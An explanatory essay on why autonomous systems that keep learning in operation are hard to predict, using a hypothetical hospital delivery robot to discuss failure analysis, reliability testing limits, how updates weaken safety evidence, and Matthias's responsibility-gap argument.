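# Why learning autonomous systems are hard to predict, and how this leads to lost functions and injury

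## Learning in operation, functions and foresight

A learning autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one, and that changes its own rules, parameters or stored knowledge in response to what it meets while working. Two units that start out identical may therefore behave differently after a month in different buildings. Most machines, such as lifts and dishwashers, continue to behave much as they did when new, apart from wear and faults.

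According to a familiar argument, the builders of a conventional machine can largely work out beforehand what it will do, but the builders of a learning machine cannot, because its later behaviour depends on experience it has not had yet. Sooner or later, the argument continues, the learning machine will do something nobody foresaw, and the result will be a lost function, a useless machine or an injured person. The philosopher Andreas Matthias bases a claim about moral responsibility on the first half of this argument. How much of the argument holds depends on what "learning", "predict" and "function" mean, and people who write about the subject use all three terms loosely.

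A hospital delivery robot illustrates the terms. It carries medicines, samples and meals between wards, along corridors it shares with staff, patients and visitors, and it must not strike anyone. It sounds a warning tone as it approaches people, drives itself to a charging dock and reports its battery level.

### A conventional robot, a frozen one and one that learns

Suppose three manufacturers each build this robot.

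The first robot is conventional and follows rules its programmers wrote. It stops when anything comes within a metre, and it takes the north corridor unless the corridor's door is shut. Its behaviour changes only when a part wears out or breaks, or somebody modifies it. The European Commission's (2025) *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* exclude software that runs purely on rules "defined solely by natural persons" from the legal term "AI system".

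The second robot steers by a frozen model, a neural network that its makers stopped training before the robot entered any hospital. The network is a large set of adjustable numbers (weights) that together turn camera images into steering commands. Nobody wrote its rules, and nobody can point to the weight that makes the robot slow down for a wheelchair. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes this problem in engineering terms. A designer can normally trace each detailed requirement of a part up to the needs of the whole aircraft, but cannot do so through thousands of learned weights. Freezing the model still has a benefit, because the network in the ward is the same one that ran on the test track.

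The third robot starts as an exact copy of the second but keeps training. After each trip it makes a small adjustment to its weights, called an update, based on how the trip went. The FAA calls the second kind "learned" AI and the third "learning" AI. It accepts that nobody can qualify every version of a learning AI, so the safety argument has to cover the learning process itself. The European Commission uses "adaptiveness" to mean that a system's behaviour changes in use, so the same input may produce a different result than before. It treats adaptiveness as separate from autonomy and does not require it of an AI system. The second robot is therefore fully autonomous even though it learns nothing on the ward. A translation program that adapts to one translator's corrections learns in operation, although it only makes suggestions.

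The second robot becomes harder to distinguish from the third when a manufacturer collects data from robots in service, retrains the model and sends out a new version. The FAA still counts this as learned AI, provided that each new version passes its own safety assurance first. This test is clear when there is one release a year. Some online services release a new version every few minutes, which leaves time for little more than automatic checks, and in practice this is mostly the same as learning in operation. A system can also keep learning while its model stays fixed. *Learning on the Job*, a 2026 paper, concerns software agents that keep learning from deployment feedback although their weights never change. Such agents can store what they learn outside the model.

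### Which systems learn in operation today

Builders want systems to keep learning in operation because no training set covers everything they will meet. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) make this case for reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error from a reward signal, in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*. They argue that a fixed system is enough when it can represent the whole problem. A checkers program that has provably solved the game has nothing left to learn, but a hospital robot does, because floors wear, wards move and its motors age.

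Even so, most systems in use are frozen. Behdin and colleagues report that most deployed reinforcement learning follows a "train-then-fix" pattern, with examples ranging from the Go program AlphaGo to controllers for stratospheric balloons and fusion reactors. Developers also train language models, the systems behind chatbots, once and then freeze them. For machines that act in the physical world, *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) similarly concludes that the current class of models cannot grow after deployment. It proposes a frozen core with a separate memory that the machine writes in the field. The paper is not a neutral source on existing models, since it promotes an alternative, but the FAA also treats learning systems on aircraft as a research topic.

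Online services are the main exception. Recommendation software, which picks the next song, video or advertisement, commonly learns from its users' behaviour while in use, a practice that *CS3* (2026) calls widely adopted in the industry. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a loop that streams user actions into a recommender's training and copies the updated model back to the live servers every 10 minutes. The Chinese video platform Kuaishou runs a similar loop in an advertising system that serves more than 400 million people a day, according to *TAGR* (2026).

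Behdin and colleagues add two cases outside recommendation systems. Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, repeats its cycle of release, feedback and retraining every 1.5 to 2 hours. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that matches drivers to riders and updates itself from the results. Lyft's engineers said that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they compared the system with the old method in extensive live experiments before extending it worldwide.

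Researchers are also developing ways for language models to keep changing after their initial training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a mid-sized model edit its own weights by its own reasoning, without any training procedure. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems by 6.6 percentage points. The model learned from practice problems in a laboratory session, not in operation, and The Rio Times, in *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), found no independent replication. Google researchers have published a method in which a model uses scheduled offline periods to move what it picked up during use into its long-term weights. Search Engine Journal, in *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, describes this as research, not a product. Inc. Russia reports that a start-up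 named Trajectory already sells a more modest system, which retrains openly available models on feedback from customers' own applications.

Most systems known to learn in operation choose advertisements, songs or lines of code, where a bad update loses some clicks. Most machines that could cause an injury such as a broken hip stop learning before they are put into use. Claims about injury from learning in operation therefore rest more on experiments and reasoning than on recorded accidents.

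### Randomness, opacity and complexity

Learning and non-determinism are separate properties, and a system can have either without the other. Yet people often attribute the unpredictability of learning machines to something other than learning, most often randomness. In a Royal Academy of Engineering interview, for example, the systems engineer David Short uses "self-learning" and "non-deterministic" interchangeably, and contrasts both with deterministic systems, in which a given input always yields the same output.

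Suppose the delivery robot can reach a ward by a north or a south corridor. It stores an expected travel time for each and always takes the corridor with the lower one. The stored times start at 60 seconds for the north and 70 for the south. After every trip, the robot moves the stored time for that corridor halfway towards the actual time. The rule involves no randomness. One morning a parked bed holds the robot up, and the north trip takes 100 seconds. The stored time rises to 80, and the next delivery goes south. An identical robot on the floor above, which met no bed, still goes north. An engineer with the full log could reproduce every choice of both robots, but could not have predicted the evening before which way either would go at noon, because nobody knew a bed would be in the way.

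Behdin and colleagues distinguish a policy, π, from a learning rule, σ. A policy takes the agent's present state and returns its action (strictly, the probability of each action). A learning rule takes the entire history of what the agent has observed and done and returns a policy. An engineer can predict a fixed machine from π and the future situation, but to predict a learning machine the engineer needs σ, the future situation and everything that will happen to the machine before then. This is true even if σ involves no chance.

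Conversely, a frozen model's answers can vary. A language model builds its answer one word fragment at a time, normally drawing each fragment partly at random. At a setting called temperature zero, it always takes the most likely fragment. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, showed that identical questions often get different answers even at this setting. The company's engineers sent the same request 1,000 times to one large model, with its weights unchanged, and got 80 different answers, according to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison, summarising the work, traces the variation to server load. A busy server processes more requests together, and the batch size slightly alters the arithmetic. Once the engineers had made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.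 The FAA describes learned AI as "fixed and deterministic", but a fixed model is not necessarily deterministic.

Opacity is the second substitute. A system is opaque when people cannot see why it does what it does. *How the machine thinks*, an article on spam filters, credit scoring and similar systems, separates three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, readers who lack technical training, and the character and scale of machine learning itself. In *Part 1: Autonomous Systems and Safety*, the roboticist Alan Winfield (2017) rightly lists learning and the black-box problem as separate obstacles to safety assurance. He goes too far in calling it impossible to examine a trained network for its reasons. An engineer can read every weight and test what each part does, though turning the results into a reason is hard. Learning and opacity can also occur separately. The corridor robot learns,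 but everything it has learned is held in two numbers that anyone can read off a screen, while a frozen network of a billion weights is opaque but does not change.

Complexity is the third reason these systems are hard to predict. Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, points out in *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021) that separate autonomous systems in one environment can produce results nobody expected, even when each works well alone. Ten delivery robots that never learn, each following simple written rules and giving way to the others, could block a corridor. Dstl also notes that autonomous systems are worth having because they can respond to situations nobody programmed, and that this same ability makes their behaviour hard to vouch for. This is true of systems that don't learn as well as those that do, so learning is not the cause.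 Learning adds the narrower difficulty that a machine's future rules depend on what happens to it now.

### Three kinds of foresight

Nobody can predict the next number on a roulette wheel, but over many spins a wheel with 37 pockets will land on seven about once in 37 spins, and it will never land on 40. A machine's behavior can likewise be unpredictable in a single case while its long-run frequencies and its limits are highly predictable.

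Exact prediction means stating what the system will do in a given future situation, for example that the robot will wait ten seconds and then turn back if a trolley blocks the pharmacy door at noon. Statistical prediction means estimating how often the system will fail over many uses, but not when, for example that the robot will fail to complete about two deliveries in a thousand. A guaranteed limit rules out some behaviour whatever the system learns, for example driving faster than one metre per second.

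Engineers already work with the second kind. Dstl notes that for aircraft it is usually a probability of failure per flying hour. In the Royal Academy of Engineering interview, Short gives the example of the driverless taxi company Waymo, which claims 92% less injury and 88% fewer vehicle damage claims than an average competent human driver. These are the company's own figures, and the interview doesn't give the mileage behind them. They describe a fleet over many journeys and don't predict what will happen on any single ride. Short adds that outsiders cannot predict how an individual human driver will react either. Society lets people drive because training and experience give it confidence in most of them.

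Guaranteed limits, by contrast, do not depend on predicting what the machine will choose. If a mechanical governor caps the speed of the robot's motor, the cap holds whichever corridor the robot has learned to use, as long as the governor works and the learning cannot alter it. Dstl identifies requirements of the form "the system should never" as especially valuable for this kind of assurance.

The usual argument does not separate these kinds of prediction. The corridor robot shows that exact prediction fails for a learning machine, but that alone does not explain lost functions and injury. A hospital that could not predict exactly what the robot would do could still run it safely with a known failure rate and a few firm limits. Learning causes harm mainly when it changes the machine so much that the measured failure rate no longer applies, or when it changes behaviour that no limit covers.

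### Main functions, secondary functions and harm

A system's main function is the task it exists to perform, which for the delivery robot is delivering. A secondary function is a supporting task whose loss leaves the main function working. The robot's secondary functions are its warning tone, docking and battery reports. Losing a secondary function can still stop the main one later. For example, a robot that can no longer find its dock keeps delivering only until its battery runs out.

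Harm to persons is an outcome, not a function. It means injury to anyone, whether or not they work with the machine, and it can occur with or without the loss of either kind of function. According to the *RAIN Principles for Safe Autonomous Systems White Paper*, which covers robots in hazardous workplaces, the risk is likely to fall mainly on workers. Dstl has in mind settings more like a hospital corridor when it asks for special care over bystanders, who bear the risk but are less likely to benefit directly.

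Whether a function is called main or secondary is a poor guide to how serious its loss will be. A robot that sits in its dock all day has lost its main function but has hurt no one, provided that nobody is waiting for urgent medicine. A robot whose warning tone has failed still delivers everything on time, and staff may not notice the fault for weeks, until a patient on crutches steps backwards into its path. The tone is secondary by definition, but it is also a safeguard. Aviation engineers instead grade each failure by its effect, on a five-step scale from no safety effect to catastrophic.

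The distinction matters when designers decide which parts of a machine may learn. A chapter in *The Future of Software Quality Assurance* (2020) proposes limiting self-learning, for now, to functions that are not directly relevant to safety. This is sensible if the designers have correctly identified the functions that keep people safe. But most would probably class a feature that adjusts the tone's volume in response to complaints from night staff as a matter of comfort, even though it can affect safety.

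## How engineers predict a fixed machine, and why a change voids the evidence

Engineers have an established procedure for finding out which of a machine's functions keep people safe and how likely each one is to fail. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the usual sequence. Engineers list the hazards, estimate how likely and how serious each one is, and choose safeguards. They turn the safeguards into written requirements, build the machine to meet them and check that it does. Once the machine is in service, they monitor it and document every change, including routine maintenance. This produces a statistical prediction, for example that the delivery robot will fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. All the evidence for that prediction comes from the particular machine the engineers studied.

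### What can go wrong, and how badly

Engineers start from a specification, a written statement of what the machine must do and under what conditions. For the conventional delivery robot, it might require a top speed of one metre per second, a stop whenever anything comes within a metre, a warning tone near people and a return to the dock when the battery falls to 20%. It would also describe the workplace, such as an indoor space with dry, level floors. This description matters as much as the list of duties, because a robot that stops in time on a dry floor may slide on a wet one, and the engineers' findings do not cover wet floors unless they tested some.

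The engineers then carry out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They go through the robot part by part, list each way a part could fail, work out what would follow and grade the result. For example, a broken wire silences the loudspeaker, and a worn brake pad lengthens the stopping distance. A wrong bit in the computer's memory may have no effect if the program never reads it. *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, 2019) describes how a physical fault may cause an error (a wrong value inside the machine), which may in turn cause a failure (wrong behaviour observable from outside). Only a fraction of faults lead to a failure.

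The best-known scale for grading the consequences of a failure comes from the car industry. It runs from 1 to 10 and appears in the handbook on failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) that the industry's American and German bodies, AIAG and VDA, published jointly in 2019. The handbook calls the main function the "primary function". The right-hand column applies the scale to the delivery robot.

| Severity | Effect in a car | Example for the delivery robot |
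|---|---|---|
| 10 | Danger to the health of occupants or other road users | The brakes fail and the robot hits a patient |
| 9 | Breach of regulations | The robot's radio transmits above its legal power |
| 8 | Loss of the primary function | The robot no longer leaves its dock |
| 7 | Degraded primary function | Deliveries take twice as long |
| 6 | Loss of a secondary function | Battery reports stop |
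| 5 | Degraded secondary function | Battery reports arrive an hour late |
| 4 to 2 | Unpleasant look, sound or feel, from very to slightly objectionable | A wheel squeaks |
| 1 | No noticeable effect | The log contains a duplicate entry |

Loss of a secondary function thus ranks below loss of the main function, and both rank below danger to people. But the grade depends on the worst effect of the failure, however the function is classed. Docking and the warning tone are both secondary functions, yet loss of docking deserves an 8 because it ends in a flat battery, and loss of the warning tone deserves a 10 because it can endanger people. An engineer who traces each failure to its final effect will therefore catch a safeguard that the designers had classed as a comfort feature.

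Jenihhin and colleagues point out that engineers can measure fault rates objectively, but that deciding whether a consequence counts as a failure, and how critical it is, remains subjective. Standards prescribe rules for these decisions, but engineers still have some room to argue for a milder class.

FMEA also covers only the failures that someone has thought of. A loudspeaker has a short list of failures: it can be silent, too quiet or stuck on. Engineers can't write such a list for the millions of weights in a steering network, because no single weight has its own function that could fail. They can only enter the whole network as one part with a vague failure mode, "steers wrongly", and look for safeguards around it. If the network keeps learning, that entry also has to cover any later version of the network.

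### Failure rates of parts

Engineers can estimate how often physical parts will fail. Manufacturers run large batches of a motor or a chip, count the failures, and commonly report the rate in FIT ("failures in time"), the number of failures per billion hours of operation. Suppose the robot's drive motor contributes 4,000 FIT, its motor controller 3,000, its distance sensor 5,000 and its computer 8,000. The robot stops working if any one of them fails, so the rates add up to 20,000 FIT, or one failure every 50,000 hours on average.

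Duplicating a part reduces the chance of losing its function. If each of a robot's two brakes fails on average once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 100 million. Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that engineers can analyse reliability accurately only if few parts interact and the interactions are easy to model. Wear also changes failure rates, so maintenance crews replace brake pads on a schedule to keep the rates close to those used in the calculation.

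### Checking the program

Software does not wear out, so failure rates for parts are little help in predicting its faults. A program that steers wrongly at one particular doorway has had that fault since its release, but nobody notices until a robot reaches that doorway. Engineers therefore verify software by checking it against its specification. They trace each requirement to the code that implements it, run analysis tools, and sometimes use a model checker, which explores every state the program can reach. For the conventional robot, they could show that even in situations no tester tried, no path through the program keeps the motor running while the distance reading is below a metre.

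Verification establishes that the engineers built the robot to its specification. They still need validation to find out whether the specification was the right one. A robot may obey the one-metre rule perfectly and still drive into a glass door that its sensor cannot detect.

This step is already weaker for a frozen network. The National Academies explain that nobody writes a functional specification for a learned component. Engineers have a set of training examples instead, which is always incomplete because no one can collect every combination of inputs. They have to assume that the network's responses vary smoothly between the examples, which is hard to justify for some learning methods. Mathematical proofs cover only narrow properties of networks and do not scale to large networks, so engineers verify them mostly by testing. Even a good test score can mislead. One system that told bears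 from dogs relied on the snow in the background of the bear pictures, and a test set with the same snow would not have revealed this.

*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) lists what traditional safety engineering assumes: a responsible person who can take over, deterministic behaviour that makes testing meaningful, a well-defined operating context, and a correct and complete specification before operation begins. Even with a frozen network, the hospital robot lacks such a specification, and a busy public corridor is hard to define as an operating context. Continued learning makes the specification problem worse. If examples serve as the specification, every trip on the ward adds to the learning robot's specification without anyone reviewing the additions.

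### How long a test has to run without a failure

When engineers cannot prove what they need to, they run the machine and count failures. They can use a short calculation to find how much evidence a run without failures provides.

Suppose the robot fails at a constant rate of r per hour. Its chance of getting through one hour is 1 − r, and its chance of getting through T hours is (1 − r) multiplied by itself T times. For small r this is almost exactly exp(−rT), where exp is the exponential function. Now suppose the robot runs for T hours without a failure, and the engineers want to rule out a true rate of r or worse. A robot that bad would survive the test with a probability of at most exp(−rT). They choose T so that this probability is 5%. Solving exp(−rT) = 0.05 gives rT = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

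T ≈ 3 / r.

Engineers then claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below r. This means that a robot with a failure rate of r or higher would have had at least a 95% chance of failing during such a test. It doesn't mean that 95% of the robots are good. If one failure does occur, the same claim requires about 4.7/r hours of testing in total.

To show fewer than one failure in 10,000 hours, one robot must run for 30,000 hours without a fault, which takes about three years and five months of nonstop operation. A hundred identical robots can do it in 300 hours, less than two weeks. But one failure in 10,000 hours is far too many if each could injure someone, since ten robots running nonstop accumulate 87,600 hours a year and would fail about nine times at that rate. A limit of one failure in a million hours requires 3 million failure-free hours, which a hundred identical robots would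 accumulate in about three and a half years. That is slow and expensive but possible, and hours in service with customers count the same way as test hours. For one failure in a billion hours, the formula gives 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years for a single machine.

### What testing cannot show about ordinary software

Passenger aircraft depend on software and have to meet requirements of that last order. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, gives the testing time for a system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. These figures are for conventional software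 that does not learn.

Butler and Finelli then examined two ways around the problem. One was to predict the final version's reliability from its repair history. As testers find bugs and programmers fix them, the gaps between failures lengthen, and a statistical model extrapolates from that trend. They fitted such a model to published data on six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input had fallen from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed successive bugs. But reaching the required reliability would have meant finding much rarer bugs, and the last one alone would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find, depending on the program.

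The other way was to apply to software the redundancy that works for brakes. Several teams write the same program separately, and the machine acts on the majority answer. The gain depends on the versions failing independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs each, and versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli explain that the physics of chip failure gives some reason to assume independence, whereas programming errors come from human reasoning. Testing could show that unreliable programs do not fail independently, but it could never confirm that extremely reliable programs do, because their joint failures would be too rare to observe.

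Their calculation allows an exception for software that rarely receives input. Software that receives an input once a month, and that testers can run ten times a second, would need only 16 days of testing. A delivery robot processes camera images all day, so its testing can't be shortened this way.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion after considering growth models, redundancy and arguments from good engineering practice as well as testing. All of these methods ran into limits as the requirements became stricter. Even combined, they fell short, often by several orders of magnitude. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that engineers had to accept that "no solution exists, at present, for the validation of ultra-high dependability" where complex software is involved. Society could use such systems with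 limited confidence, refuse to use them, or openly accept a weaker requirement for a while.

Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found this still valid, with some changes in detail. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, and the doubt was now whether the simulation and the program that checks its results were correct. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of the British nuclear plant Sizewell B had been allowed one failure in 10 million demands, and a proposed newer design was allowed one in a billion. Some readers had credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed numerical limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated. They objected that the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and what engineers already know about similar systems.

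Regulators have mostly accepted the gap, requiring good development practice but not a measured failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites an aviation software standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the methods for doing so "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Strigini remarked in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, at a workshop in June 2025, that expensive analyses showing accidents to be as improbable as the rules require are "so often wrong".

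Conventional machines are therefore less predictable than is usually argued. Engineers can predict the failure of parts well and can test the whole machine for moderately rare failures, but for rarer ones they rely largely on judgement. Learning in operation does little to reduce predictability for the rarest failures, which testing could never measure. The loss is greatest for failure rates between about one in a thousand hours and one in a few million hours, which a manufacturer could have measured by running a fleet of identical robots for long enough. A hospital delivery robot falls in that range.

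### The machine on test and the machine in use

The formula T ≈ 3/r assumes that the failure rate r stays the same during and after the test. Butler and Finelli explain in a footnote that they set aside failure rates that change over time because testers would have to put the system into a random state for each moment of interest and test it there, which would require even more testing. But a changing failure rate is normal for a robot that learns.

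Suppose the learning robot collects experience during the week and installs an updated version every Sunday night. By the following Sunday, that version has run for at most 168 hours. If it has had no failures, the formula supports a claim, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than once in 56 hours. The manufacturer's 30,000 failure-free hours before delivery were on an earlier version, as were last week's 168. If the robot instead updates after every trip, each version is tested for only one trip.

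Testing more robots does not solve this problem if the robots keep learning. A hundred frozen robots with the same network run 16,800 hours in a week, which supports a limit of one failure in 5,600 hours for each robot if none fails. A hundred learning robots that each spend the week in a different building finish it with different networks. If none fails, the week still limits the fleet's average failure rate to one in 5,600 hours, but the average would be the same if ninety-nine robots never failed and one failed every 56 hours. A hospital that owned that one robot could not learn its failure rate from the other ninety-nine. The average also goes out of date as the robots keep learning.

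Even if the network is frozen, the evidence for it depends on where it is used. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system that developers train on patients at a university hospital and then install in a hospital that treats military veterans or people in rural areas. The system is the same, but cases that were rare at the first hospital are common at the second, and its error rate rises. The National Academies conclude that a system needs a permanent outer loop in places where new kinds of object keep appearing, which engineers call open worlds. In this loop, somebody detects the novelty, collects examples of it, retrains the model and checks it again. A hospital robot meets new bed designs and cleaning machines, so its test results would not stay valid for ten years even if its network never changed.

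### Does every change void the evidence?

Winfield argues in an article on Robohub that safety assurance assumes the certified system will never change. A learning system changes by definition, so its certification becomes invalid as soon as it learns something. He says this is why aircraft autopilots don't learn. He calls the problem "hard but not intractable".

Safety rules come close to treating any change as voiding the evidence. IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, accepts a record of past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Even a slightly different version does not qualify, however harmless the change looks. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report for the British nuclear regulator, ONR, notes that systems which keep learning need extra work to assure their safety, because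 their behaviour can drift and become unsafe. The report assumes pre-trained systems unless otherwise stated.

The standard's condition is too strong as a claim about evidence, as *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) argues. After a small change, the old record is no longer a sample from the process that engineers want to predict and is somewhat less relevant, but it still counts as evidence. Small changes can ruin reliability but rarely do, and it is hard to tell how much less relevant the record has become. Other rules already treat earlier systems as relevant. US regulators clear many new medical devices by comparison with one already on the market, and French railway law lets operators change a system if the result is at least as safe overall as before.

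Some changes barely weaken the evidence. The robot from the previous section learns only two travel times, which it uses to choose between two corridors. It will always drive down one of them, so engineers who have tested both have covered every choice it can learn to make. Salako and colleagues describe another favourable case, in which designers add an independent monitor that can only trigger the safety action. The new system then fails dangerously only in situations where the old one did. They still leave a little doubt, because added safety equipment has occasionally made things worse.

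Most updates to a network offer no such guarantee, but engineers may still be fairly sure that the new version is no worse than the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated what that confidence is worth. Suppose the old version is known to fail with probability p on each task, and the engineers are confident to degree c that the new version is no worse. With probability c, then, the new version fails at most as often as p. With probability 1 − c it is worse, and since nobody knows how much worse, the cautious assumption is that it fails every time. The expected failure probability of the new version is then at most

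c × p + (1 − c).

Suppose the old robot fails to complete two deliveries in a thousand. If the engineers are 99.9% sure that the update did no harm, the upper limit on the new robot's failure rate is about three in a thousand, and most of the old evidence still applies. If they are 99% sure, the limit is twelve in a thousand. At 90% it is over a hundred in a thousand, and the old record is nearly useless until the new version has its own. The limit is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that a harmful update makes the robot fail every delivery, which few updates do. Successful deliveries by the new version can lower the estimate. Once the old robot has a good record, nearly all of the uncertainty about the new one comes from doubt about the update.

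Engineers can also overestimate a new version's reliability if they take the old version's estimated reliability as their starting estimate, even when the new version is certainly better. Littlewood and colleagues show that this happens after some failure-free testing. An improvement may turn a fault that a few tests would expose into a smaller one that the same tests miss. Passing those tests is therefore weaker evidence about the improved version than it would have been about the old one.

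Much of the evidence therefore remains valid after one careful change, and Winfield's "any certification" is wrong about the evidence in that case. But doubt can build up over a long series of changes. If the robot updates every Sunday, and the engineers are 99.9% sure each time that the new version is no worse than the last, their doubts may add up to 5.2% after a year. The same formula then allows about 54 failed deliveries in a thousand, up from two, unless fresh testing has made up the difference. Even 99.9% is a generous assumption, because Salako and colleagues expect confidence in changes that somebody designed and can defend, such as a repair of known defects or a replacement built by better methods. An automatic update shifts many weights at once for reasons nobody has examined, and the new version can lose an ability that no one was checking.

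A fresh check of each version before it goes to work would restore the evidence, and some regulators now agree with manufacturers in advance on which changes need one. According to the National Academies, a proper check of a learned component is demanding. A team independent of the people who trained the model collects its own data, measures the error rate in each kind of situation, looks for shortcuts such as the snow behind the bears, and tests whether the component notices inputs unlike anything in its training. Even then, the result depends on an assumption that cannot be tested before deployment, that the unfamiliar situations the team thought of resemble the ones the machine will meet. The National Academies conclude that current learned components, including frozen ones, fall short of safety-critical standards. A robot that changes itself after every trip would need the whole check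 again before its next delivery.

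## Why the design of a learning machine does not settle its later behaviour

Engineers cannot predict every later version of a learning robot from its learning rule alone. The rule stays the same, but each new version depends on both the previous version and what the robot has just encountered, which the engineers do not know when they write the rule. Checking the rule once therefore cannot replace checking each new version.

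### The update rule and the missing history

Each update has the form

new parameters = U(old parameters, what was just met).

Call the robot's parameters on leaving the factory w₀ and its experiences, in order, e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on. The first update gives w₁ = U(w₀, e₁). The next gives w₂ = U(w₁, e₂), which is U(U(w₀, e₁), e₂). After n updates,

wₙ = U(… U(U(w₀, e₁), e₂) …, eₙ).

The designer chooses U and w₀, and the hospital supplies e₁ through eₙ. Behdin and colleagues describe a learning rule σ that combines this chain of updates into a single step, taking the whole history at once.

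A designer can test a robot whose parameters are frozen in many kinds of situation in advance, but would have to test a learning robot in each situation after each possible history. Even if the robot meets only two kinds of floor, there are 1,048,576 possible histories after twenty stops. Many of these may lead to nearly the same parameters, but the designer has to show this for the particular learning rule.

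### Two identical robots and a wet floor

Suppose the delivery robot starts braking when a person is d metres ahead. A fixed distance would go out of date as the brake pads wear, so the robot learns it. The distance starts at 1.0 m. After every stop, the robot measures the distance x that it needed and changes d by

0.1 × (x − d),

which moves d a tenth of the way towards x.

Two robots leave the factory with the same software. One goes to a ward with dry floors, where it always needs 0.6 m to stop. Its first stop lowers d from 1.0 to 0.96 m and its second to 0.924 m. Each update shrinks the gap between d and x by a tenth, so after n stops

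d = x + (1.0 − x) × 0.9ⁿ.

After twenty stops, 0.9ⁿ is about 0.12 and d is about 0.65 m. The other robot goes to a ward where the floors are always wet and it needs 1.2 m to stop, so after twenty stops its d is about 1.18 m.

The robot from the dry ward turns into a corridor that a cleaner has just mopped, and a visitor steps out in front of it. It starts to brake 0.65 m from the visitor but needs 1.2 m to stop. If the brakes slow it evenly, it hits the visitor at about two thirds of its original speed. The robot from the wet ward would have needed at most two centimetres more to stop in time.

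A robot that had never learned, and still braked at 1.0 m, would also have hit the visitor, at about 40% of its speed. Learning made the collision worse for one robot and nearly prevented it for the other. But a test on a wet track could have revealed the non-learning robot's fault before delivery, whereas the 0.65 m setting did not exist until a robot learned it on the dry ward.

The order of events also matters. If a robot makes twenty dry stops and then twenty wet ones, d ends at about 1.13 m. With the same forty stops in the opposite order, it ends at about 0.67 m. A designer who knew how many wet and dry floors the robot would meet could not work out its braking distance without also knowing their order.

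The designer can still prove limits on d that hold for every possible history. The update replaces d with 0.9d + 0.1x, a weighted average that always lies between d and x. So d stays between the lowest and highest of its starting value and the stopping distances the robot has measured. If d starts between 0.6 and 1.2 m, and every floor in the hospital gives a stopping distance in that range, it stays there for as long as the robot runs.

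This guaranteed limit holds only if the measurements are accurate. Twenty false readings of zero from a broken sensor would bring d down to 0.12 m. The limit is also too loose to prevent collisions, since a robot that brakes at 0.6 m cannot stop in time on a wet floor. The designer can calculate before building any robots that the lowest value d can reach is shorter than the longest stopping distance, so some histories lead to a collision.

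### The argument from lifts and a robot dog

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, makes a general argument from cases of this sort. In one, a lift system in an office tower keeps adapting to the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own parameters since installation. Matthias also imagines an advanced version of AIBO, a robot dog that Sony had sold since 1999. The dog keeps adjusting its walk, learns that galloping saves battery power, and injures a small child while running around the flat. Although this case is hypothetical, Sony's researchers had already used modified dogs to develop new gaits.

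His argument has five premises, and only some of them depend on learning in operation. He begins with programmers, who he thinks are losing control over the finished product. A programmer who writes every statement can inspect and correct it, but the maker of a neural network gets a table of weights and can only test the network from outside. This opacity remains even if the network stops learning. In one of his cases, a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images raises false alarms, and it would raise the same ones if it learned nothing after installation.

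The next premise is that a machine's surroundings, rather than a program fixed at the start, increasingly shape its behaviour. This restates the update equation, and it does apply specifically to learning in operation. Matthias's further claim that makers typically cannot predict or control this influence is too strong. A hospital can decide when to mop its floors, and the designer of the braking rule can limit the effect of any floor.

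He then argues that useful machines have to learn, and so make mistakes, while they work. If a conference occupies the 34th floor for a week, idle lifts should wait there until it ends. A lift system that uses reinforcement learning discovers this by trial and error, so "errors are unavoidable features of any reinforcement learning system". This is largely right, because a learner that never tries an uncertain action may never find a better one. But an error here is only a choice that was not the best available. A robot that picks one of ten corridors at random on every tenth trip, and otherwise takes the best, will take a worse corridor on 9% of its trips. The designer knows that figure in advance, and each of those trips only takes longer. Errors injure people when the actions a machine may try include dangerous ones. The braking robot never experiments, and its error came from relying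 on experience that did not fit the new floor.

Matthias also points out that people often cannot supervise a machine, either because it has information they lack or because it works too fast for them. His examples include car navigation, radar-based flight control and the computer that controls a nuclear power plant, none of which has to learn in operation. Lack of supervision is a danger with any autonomous machine, but if the machine learns, people may also fail to notice that its behaviour has changed.

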